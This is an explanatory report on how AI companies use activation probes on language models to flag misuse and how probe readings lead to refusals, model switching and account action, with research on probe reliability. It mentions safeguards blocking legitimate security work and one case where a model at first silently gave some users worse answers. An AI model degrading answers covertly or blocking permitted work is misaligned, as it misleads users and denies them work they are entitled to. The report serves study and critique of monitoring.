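# Using a language model's internal probe readings as evidence in decisions about users

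## What a probe reading is and how it can lead to a decision about a person

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text to score some property of that text, such as how likely it is to be a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers first built probes to study how neural networks work, and AI companies now also run them on live conversations to detect misuse. Anthropic announced six probes for cybersecurity misuse with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was also expanding its ability to block traffic it identified as malicious. A company can therefore refuse a request, or take a harsher step against the person who sent it, partly because of a probe's score. How far a company may rely on that score is partly a question of statistics and partly one of law and the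 philosophy of evidence.

### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer adds numbers to the list's existing values, computed from that token and the ones before it. The list after a given layer is called the activation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries.

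The model already computes these numbers to produce its reply, so running a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model requires about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A company can therefore score every conversation it hosts.

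The simplest kind of probe is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced for networks that classify images in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Like a thermometer, a probe takes measurements without influencing what it measures, but its scale comes from examples that somebody has labelled.

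Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a plain case of how the training goes. He starts from 450 short prompts, each with the label "safe" or "unsafe". "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. He runs each prompt through the model, records the activations at one layer and averages them over the last eight tokens, which leaves one list of numbers, x, per prompt. Training then looks for a list of weights w, one for each number in x, and an offset b, such that the formula

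score = sigmoid(w · x + b)

comes out near 1 for the unsafe prompts and near 0 for the safe ones. The term w · x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any total z into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. The language model itself does not change at any point. Geometrically, w is a single direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and two texts whose activations differ only at right angles to that direction get the same score.

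A probe reading is the score a probe gives to one input, before any decision is made. It looks like a probability, but 0.7 means a 70% chance only if the probe is well calibrated. The reading is also a prediction of how the labeller would have labelled the input, and the labeller is often another machine. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had the language model GPT-4o write and label their training examples, and Cunningham and colleagues took their labels from another classifier. The probe will tend to learn any systematic mistake in the labels.

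A conversation has an activation for every token, so the developer has to combine thousands of token scores into one reading for the exchange (the user's request and the model's reply). If the reading is the mean score, a long harmless text can dilute a short harmful passage. For this reason, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) designed a probe that picks out the highest-scoring tokens when detecting cyberattack requests to Google's model, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the reading is the maximum score, one token with an abnormally high score could flag an entire harmless exchange. They train their probe on averages over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In use, they update a running average as the model writes, so the system can stop a reply halfway.

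An invented example, with the same model and weights throughout, shows how much this choice matters. In a text of 200 tokens, w · x + b equals −2 everywhere except in one ten-token passage, where it equals 4. The mean gives a reading of 0.15, the maximum gives 0.98, and the highest 16-token average gives 0.85. If only one token reaches 4, the maximum is still 0.98, but the highest 16-token average drops to 0.16.

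### Thresholds and errors

To act on a reading, a company needs a threshold. A reading at or above the threshold is a flag. Suppose a probe has scored 1,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, with these (again invented) results:

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged, of 1,000 | Harmful requests flagged, of 10 | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.5% | 40% |
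| 0.7 | 20 | 7 | 2% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 9 | 10% | 90% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the system flags, and the true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that it flags. Each row of the table is an operating point, which is a pair of these rates. At 0.7 the system flags seven of the ten harmful requests, but 20 of its 27 flags are on harmless requests, because those are much more common.

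All three rows use the same probe. Choosing between them means choosing whose errors to tolerate, and companies make that choice deliberately. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 block a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and that it made this margin larger than for earlier models. It does not describe these classifiers as probes, but the same tradeoff applies to any score.

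Research papers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, there are 10,000 ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one, and the harmful request scores higher in about 93% of them, if pairs whose scores fall between the same two thresholds count as half. This AUROC of 0.93 is the same for every row of the table, so it doesn't show how many harmless users a particular threshold will affect.

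The gap can be wide in practice. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to identify "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice. Their best design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, yet it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. They conclude that neither probes nor most of the alternatives they tried could be used alone where false positives directly affect users. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a starker case. It used 100 harmful requests to set the threshold for a probe on a Llama model, and that threshold would flag about 95 of them. The same threshold blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests that each shared a topic with a harmful one.

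### What a probe is not

Several other detectors do similar work, and company statements often call all of them "classifiers".

A text classifier takes only the words as input. The one in Tsatsos uses the same kind of formula as his probe, with word counts in place of activations. A text classifier does nearly as well as a probe when harmful and harmless requests use clearly different words, so careful studies include one as a baseline.

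A company can also have a second language model judge the conversation. Kramár and colleagues put the user's text after a fixed instruction and extract a verdict from the model's answer. Other developers train a dedicated "guard" model. Such a judge costs far more to run than a probe, and one that gives good verdicts may not give useful scores. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a guard model and compares it with others at thresholds that flag at most 5% of safe items. A DeepSeek model almost equalled the Iris model on F1, a common summary of accuracy, but at that limit it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for the Iris model.

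A model can also refuse a request because of its training, without any detector. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that a refusal is a single operating point, whereas a probe has one for every threshold. Across the 15 open models they tested on reworded requests, the median model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. Probe readings they took just before the reply began tended to track whether the model would refuse, which makes those readings a poor check on the refusal.

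### From a reading to an action

Company policy determines what happens after a flag. The possible actions, from least to most severe, are a second check, a refusal, routing to a weaker model, an account restriction, a ban, and a report to the authorities.

The user will usually not notice a second check. In a cascade, a suspicious reading normally leads to one, because a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Requests with low readings go through, those with high readings count as positive, and a language model checks only those in between. The probe's score may also still count after the check. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, it makes up 55% of the final score.

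Routing a request to another model can affect the user for longer than a refusal, which withholds one answer. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, most requests that the safeguards block on Fable may instead get an answer from a less capable Opus model, which then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright.

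Restrictions apply to an account rather than a single request. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings and limits on access among the company's measures, and names past violations as one of the factors OpenAI weighs. Anthropic warns business customers when violating behaviour across their whole account reaches certain thresholds, which are in addition to the threshold for each request. Information about an account can also affect how a request is handled. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" as an input to its safeguards, so two people who send the same words may get different treatment.

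Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. The company bans accounts for several reasons, including sign-ups from countries it does not serve, and does not publish how many bans began with a probe. The same page counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 2,018 were based on a machine-learning classifier rather than a match with known images. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", after trained staff have assessed the case.

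Each step from a probe reading to a decision about a person adds an inference that can be wrong. Treating a reading as a flag assumes that the threshold suits this kind of text. Treating the flag as proof of a harmful request assumes that the probe has not confused, for example, analysing malware in an authorised investigation with deploying it, which people describe in much the same language. Blaming the user assumes that the user wrote the offending text, but Anthropic's checks on Fable also cover files, search results and stored memory, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. Banning the user or reporting them to the police also assumes something about what they intend or will do next. If four such inferences are each right nine times in ten, independently of one another, all four are right only about two times in three.

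Human reviewers are supposed to catch these failures. OpenAI says it uses reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The last inference is also hard for people. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, of a type the company has not specified, flagged the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not refer it to the police. The company told a Canadian minister in February 2026 that it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required.

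## Where probe readings already act on users

Anthropic and Google both run probes on ordinary users' conversations, and each has published a technical paper about its design. The designs differ in how much a probe reading can determine without a second check. Anthropic has also announced that it uses probe readings in enforcement against users, but it has published far less about this than about refusing single requests.

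### How a reading becomes a refusal

Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's system to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of the activations from every layer of the model. The logit is this sum before the sigmoid function. Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

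The system smooths the logits with a running average, and each new token moves the average a small fraction of the way toward that token's logit. Suppose the fraction is a tenth and the average is −2, which corresponds to a score of 0.12. One token with a logit of 4 raises the average to −1.4, or a score of 0.20. Ten such tokens in a row raise it from −2 to about 1.9, or a score of 0.87.

The probe scores a reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by the exponential of its smoothed logit. A token with a logit of 4 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −2, so a low-scoring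 opening hardly affects the training. The weighting also heavily penalises a confidently high score in a harmless exchange. This is the error that harms innocent users, because a single flag blocks the rest of the reply.

When the smoothed score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained to judge the text. It then combines the two logits:

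final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The second classifier therefore cannot simply overrule the probe. Suppose it gives an exchange a logit of −3, which is a score of 0.05 and indicates that the exchange is almost certainly harmless. The final score is then 0.44 if the probe's logit is 2, and 0.70 if the probe's logit is 4.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the text classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two text classifiers did. This is a good reason to keep the probe in the final score, since it seems to add information that a second text classifier would not. If so, agreement between the probe and the classifier is stronger evidence than agreement between two text classifiers. However, the researchers measured this on exchanges in which testers sought harmful answers. On harmless requests, the probe and the classifier may still make the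 same mistakes, since they were trained on the same kind of data.

In Google's two-threshold cascade, described by Kramár and colleagues, the probe reading has more influence when it is very high or very low. The language model's verdict replaces any reading between the thresholds, but when a reading is above the upper threshold, the system can classify the request as a cyberattack from that reading alone.

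This design saves money and may not reduce accuracy. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more accurate on the clearest cases. However, the margins of error are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared.

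The same researchers report that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of probes against cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini. The live system may not use the same thresholds as the one they tested. They say only that after a positive result, Google can run "a misuse mitigation" instead of letting the model continue its reply.

### How often they flag harmless requests

Anthropic ran its weapons-screening system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this shadow deployment, the system scored real conversations but its verdicts did not take effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. More than 99% of escalated exchanges would therefore have gone through, so crossing the first threshold is very weak evidence against a user. Anthropic can set the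 threshold this low because an escalation alone does not interrupt anyone.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system of this kind in 2025. Their own measurements give a less dramatic picture:

| System | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, in their own version | 0.073% | 100% |
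| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Two systems without a probe refused fewer requests, so the drop in refusals can't be attributed to the probe. Its main advantages were that it used much less compute and resisted attacks better. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the 0.05% figure is not a false positive rate.

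An average over all traffic can also hide more frequent errors for some users. To compare the probe with text classifiers, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe alone flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did, though the researchers don't report how many more. A chemistry student therefore faces a higher risk from the probe's errors than its rate on general conversation suggests, unless the second classifier corrects them.

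In Google's paper, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts. It flagged 6.7% of harmless short security requests that resemble attacks on the surface, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and 11.5% of longer harmless security conversations, which the researchers generated artificially. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, flagged higher shares of both, at 14.1% of the short security requests and 19.7% of the conversations.

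Part of the imbalance comes from how Kramár and colleagues weighted different errors. Their measure of overall error gives a weight of 50 to a wrong flag on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a wrong flag on a harmless security request. With these weights, catching another 10% of attacks justifies flagging up to 1% more of the ordinary prompts or up to 25% more of the harmless security requests. They explain that they almost never want to call an ordinary prompt malicious, but accept an occasional mistake on a security request.

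The threshold protected security workers even less than the weights imply. The researchers set it using data that contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but no harmless security requests. The probe's training data did include such requests, but errors on them did not affect the threshold.

### Very long prompts

Programmers often give a model whole codebases to work with. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding codebases to short requests. Most of the probes had only seen short prompts in training, and several failed badly:

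| Probe design | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (three versions) | 0.0% to 0.4% | 7.8% to 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The simple average fails because a long prompt dilutes the harmful part. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so a very long text can still dilute the harmful part. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but it is more likely to flag long harmless prompts, because every extra token is another chance of an accidental high score. The worst version would have flagged four in five programmers who attached a large codebase to a harmless question.

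As a remedy, the researchers selected a probe that combines the two ideas. It takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the reading. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

### From blocking requests to acting on accounts

Google's paper is about classifying prompts, but Anthropic has gone further and linked probes to enforcement. When Carlini, Lucas and colleagues introduced the cybersecurity probes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, they wrote that Anthropic was updating its "cyber enforcement workflows" to use probe-based detection. Anthropic might now block malicious traffic in the middle of a conversation, and they expected this blocking to cause "friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

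A block takes effect at once and affects one request, while an enforcement workflow can lead to action against the account. For enforcement, the announcement doesn't specify how high a reading must be, how many flags count as a pattern, or whether a person looks at the conversation first. Public documents do not show how many account actions at Anthropic or Google are based on probe readings.

Blocking, at least, soon became standard on Anthropic's most capable public models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. The classifier decides whether to block "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". As in the weapons system, the probe reading both triggers the escalation and contributes to the decision.

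Users could easily miss that the model's internal activations play a part in this. Anthropic's public post on what the cybersecurity safeguards block mentions only "classifiers". The post sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, two of which Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block. A flag can therefore mean either prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, or "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing, where a company hires someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic acknowledges that only context, particularly who is doing the work and with whose authorisation, separates a legitimate test from a crime. It blocks such requests from everyone until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

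A block on Fable 5 can therefore be correct by Anthropic's standard and still stop a professional from doing authorised work. If Anthropic later counted such blocks against the professional's account, it would be treating lawful work as misuse.

In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice with the name of the model that takes over. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal labeled with a category for the reason, and by default the request isn't passed to another model. The interruption can also come late in a task. When Anthropic ran the model on 410 long attempts to exploit software flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of them, after 27 turns on average.

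The successor model, Claude Fable 5.1, has the same two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the model describes the probe as escalating "cyber related" traffic, where the card for Fable 5 had "suspicious". If the new wording is exact, a high reading at the first stage establishes only the topic of a conversation, not its purpose. According to the same card, Anthropic also used "monitoring linear probes" to sample conversations about finding software vulnerabilities, which a language model then graded with an aggregation method meant to protect privacy. So a reading can also select a conversation for study without the user noticing.

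Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to produce significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though more than Opus 5. To check this, it had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions in cybersecurity traffic from two older models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did. The comparison depends on how well the grading model recognises defensive work, which the safeguards themselves sometimes fail to do.

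Outside estimates of the burden on users are rough. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5's safeguards fire on something like 5% of a user's normal requests. This is one person's impression of the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and AI development together, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% measured in the shadow deployment for a single weapons system. Some of the hundredfold difference is deliberate, because Anthropic uses a safety margin, explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*, that only lets a request through if it looks "very clearly safe".

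Anthropic has since adjusted some of these safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports a change to the biology classifier that lets many more harmless requests through. Within days of the launch, Anthropic also changed the safeguard against helping rival AI developers. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable at first gave such users worse answers without telling them. After strong criticism, Anthropic announced that it would openly switch them to a weaker model. Neither account attributes the decisions to a probe, but the second case shows that a company can act on a classifier's output in a way the user cannot notice.

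### Other companies and other kinds of misuse

OpenAI also screens conversations in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first stage for biology as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether the content is related to biology. Either a probe or a small text classifier would fit that description, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI uses its models' activations. OpenAI's first stage detects a subject, unlike the first stage of Anthropic's weapons system, where Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to detect harmful exchanges from the start.

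All the probes described so far target weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic excludes several kinds of activity from the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers: financial crime, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, and fraud and scams, including social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) that involves no malware. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, but Anthropic doesn't specify which ones or how those classifiers work. A cybersecurity probe's error rates don't show how often a fraud detector would wrongly flag an honest customer, because the fraud detector would have to handle different harmless requests.

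Much other research on probes for harmful requests doesn't involve users. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested a more flexible probe on four open models. It starts as a linear probe and stops there if the score is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it adds terms that multiply activations with one another, which lets it detect combinations that a linear probe misses. On some models, the added terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompt. Adding the terms only when the first score was uncertain worked about as well as always using them, and took little more compute than the linear probe.

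With that design, a second check could take little enough compute to run on the model's own activations, without a separate classifier. However, Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested it on WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts, many of which people or models wrote to get past safeguards. Researchers can use the collection to compare how well probes separate the labels, but it contains no accounts, history or record of what anyone did with an answer, so they cannot use it to measure how often the better probe would lead a company to act against the wrong person.

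## What a reading shows: the words, the model or the person

Suppose a probe flags the question "How do I open this electronic door lock without setting off the alarm?" A company could take the flag as support for four different claims, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The words look harmful | The question resembles burglary questions in the training data | High readings for texts with this vocabulary or phrasing |
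| The request is harmful | A good answer would help someone break in | Different readings for harmful and harmless requests that use the same words, including requests from sources outside the training data |
| The model represents the harm and uses it | Something in the model's computation corresponds to the danger and affects the reply | A different reply when researchers change the relevant activations |
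| The person has a certain intent or trait | The person asking is a burglar | Facts about the person to compare with the readings |

Most published tests compare probe readings with labels on texts. These tests can support claims about the words or the request, but not about the model or the person, because they don't change the model's activations or use any facts about whoever wrote the text.

### Alarming words and harmful requests

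Researchers test whether a probe detects harm or only its usual wording by changing one and keeping the other. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary instructions and public collections of harmful requests. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests to make the topic harmless but keep the phrasing. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes identified more than 98% of the original harmful requests but also flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites.

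When GPT-4o paraphrased these rewrites, most of the flags disappeared, although the content was as harmless as before. For one collection of requests, the share flagged by a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79% to 4%. Single words also caused false flags. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, a test set that includes the question about killing a Python process.

Wang and colleagues also trained a text-only baseline that counted words and short phrases. It was right in 84% to 100% of cases, and usually in more than 95%, so the probes had little room to do better. However, they made this comparison only on requests from the same collections as the training data.

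These probes had learned phrasing and trigger words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent to probing, but their results don't show that every probe must have it. Their harmful examples probably differed from the ordinary instructions in style as well as content, so a probe could fit the training data using style alone. The researchers also asked the same models directly whether requests were harmful, and the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that the models understand harm and the probes miss it. But they tested the models' answers only on the original collections, not on the harmless rewrites, so those answers may also depend on phrasing and trigger words.

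Probes do better when their training data comes from many sources. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on three open models with 13 public collections, training each probe without the collection it was tested on. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, their Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.81. This rose to 0.91 when they followed the user's text with an instruction to classify it and took the reading at that instruction. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement didn't come from alarming words in the instruction.

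On the same collection, a Llama probe from Wang and colleagues had detected only 29% of the harmful requests. The two results are compatible because that probe was trained on a single harmful collection and scored at one fixed threshold, whereas AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks requests. David and Fomin, who work for a security company, say they do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

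Tsatsos directly tested how much information a probe adds beyond the prompt's words. His main question was whether a probe keeps working after a developer updates the model, but he also trained text-only baselines on the same prompts. XSTest suits this comparison because its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. He divided the prompts into eight groups, each with one or two kinds of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this for every group. A probe tested on harmless uses of "kill" had therefore not been trained on prompts of that kind.

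His best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. The probes on all four models did better in every round, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. So on these prompts, the probes used something that a simple text classifier could not learn from the same examples.

Tsatsos next tested the same kind of probe, trained only on XSTest, on prompts by other authors. OR-Bench is a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. He used 1,319 of its prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic. The text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.640 on these prompts. He added 500 ordinary instructions.

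| Model | Probe's AUROC on XSTest | Margin over text | Probe's AUROC on OR-Bench | Margin over text | Harmful-sounding benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

The probes' margin over the text shrank for three of the four models, and for Llama it was too small to rule out chance. The probes flagged at most 3% of the ordinary instructions and 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. They would therefore rarely flag most users by mistake, but they would wrongly flag about a third of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

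Tsatsos left the probes' threshold at the default of 0.5, but the fall in AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in OR-Bench's labels. Relying on words like "kill" wouldn't have helped the probes on XSTest, but they responded to some other appearance of harm in OR-Bench.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale for such comparisons. The floor is the score that simple features of the input, such as word counts, already achieve. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe's result then becomes

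share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applies the formula to accuracy and similar measures, but it can also help interpret Tsatsos's figures. With a ceiling of 1, the Llama probe covers 66% of the headroom on XSTest, (0.908 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), but only 8% on OR-Bench.

How much a probe can add to word counts also depends on the property being detected. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting positive or negative sentiment from activations, against 0.83 from word counts. Word counts do worse because they miss the reversal of meaning in phrases like "not bad". For toxic language, word counts alone reached 0.90.

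A text-only baseline measures what a simple classifier can learn from the text, which is less than the text contains. The model computes its activations from the text, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about any fact than the text does. A probe that beats the baseline benefits from the model's ability to interpret language, but it can't detect facts about the user that are missing from the conversation.

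### What the probe finds and what the model uses

A high score can also come from what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this, using probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another of 45 categories. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random category and keeps it wherever it appears. Since these categories have nothing to do with language, a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which category. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

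selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which gives a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have memorised most of its answers. This is one reason to prefer linear probes for studying a model.

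Researchers still use the check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one fixed category, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's category. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a high score, but a high score isn't proven to reflect the model's own processing just because selectivity is also high.

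A model may not use information that its activations clearly contain. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to detect the tense of new sentences from each network's activations. In one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time for the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% for a comparable network trained on mixed tenses, compared with 50% for guessing.

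Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these representations with random numbers, accuracy for the same design fell to about 61%. A network can therefore retain information from earlier training that it doesn't need.

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and observe the result. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's predictions change. It found that high probe accuracy did not imply that the model relied on the property. Removing one property without damaging others is difficult. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions from the activations affected the model's main task more than removing the target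 property by an older method. A drop in performance under that method was therefore weak evidence that the model used the property. Two newer methods passed the same comparison with random directions.

In current language models, too, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a probe at every layer and could detect harmful intent in a prompt well before the end of the computation, but running or skipping a single later layer could still change whether the model refused. Tsatsos ran no causal test, so his results don't show whether the models used what his probes detected.

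A company that only wants to find harmful requests doesn't need to show that its model uses the information a probe reads. The probe is useful if it reliably separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Whether the model uses the information matters when the company justifies a decision by saying that its model recognised the request as malicious, because this makes the flag sound like the judgement of a capable system that understood the conversation. If the company has only checked readings against labels, it knows that a small classifier gave a high score, and it needs a causal experiment to say more about the model.

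### Probes for the traits of users

Some probes predict characteristics of the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age group, gender, education level and socioeconomic status. They wanted chatbots to show users what the chatbot assumes about them.

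Chen and colleagues had no real conversations with reliable labels, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 conversations, instructing the models to make each one reflect a particular kind of user. They added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation and took the probe's reading at the last token of that addition. Their best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations outside the training set. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which they took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up information from the raw text.

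Garg later trained a text-only classifier on the same conversations, using single words, word pairs and short sequences of characters. It was about as accurate:

| Trait | Reading probe | Text-only classifier | Probe for steering | Success of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 95% | 97% |

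Every reading probe's accuracy was within the margin of error of the text-only classifier's. The classifier did about as well when Garg gave it only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues were in what the invented users wrote. The probes' 94% to 98% accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model forms an internal representation of the user distinct from those cues.

Garg's comparison is also not evidence against the model having such a picture of the user. The models that wrote the conversations were instructed to display the trait, so the words revealed it and left little room for any probe to show more. Garg took the probes' scores from the published paper and did not run the probes on new data. He gave the text-only classifier a harder test by training it on conversations from GPT-3.5 and testing it on those from Llama-2-Chat. Its score fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender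 and 90% for socioeconomic status, probably in part because it had learned the style of the model that wrote the training conversations. He had no matching results for the probes, which might have done better or worse.

Garg's method does support some other probes. He applied it to published probes for whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers and testing on translations between Spanish and English, the probes were right 97% of the time, while the text-only classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A probe's advantage over the text alone is easiest to see when the words that predicted the answer in training no longer do so.

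The best evidence that the model forms a picture of the user comes from a different experiment by Chen and colleagues, which the text-only baseline doesn't address. They trained a second set of probes on activations at the end of the user's message, then shifted the model's activations along the directions these probes had found. For each trait, the model answered 30 questions under contrasting settings, and GPT-4 tried to tell which answer came from which setting. It was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait. For example, when the researchers set the user's status to low, the model said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before the change.

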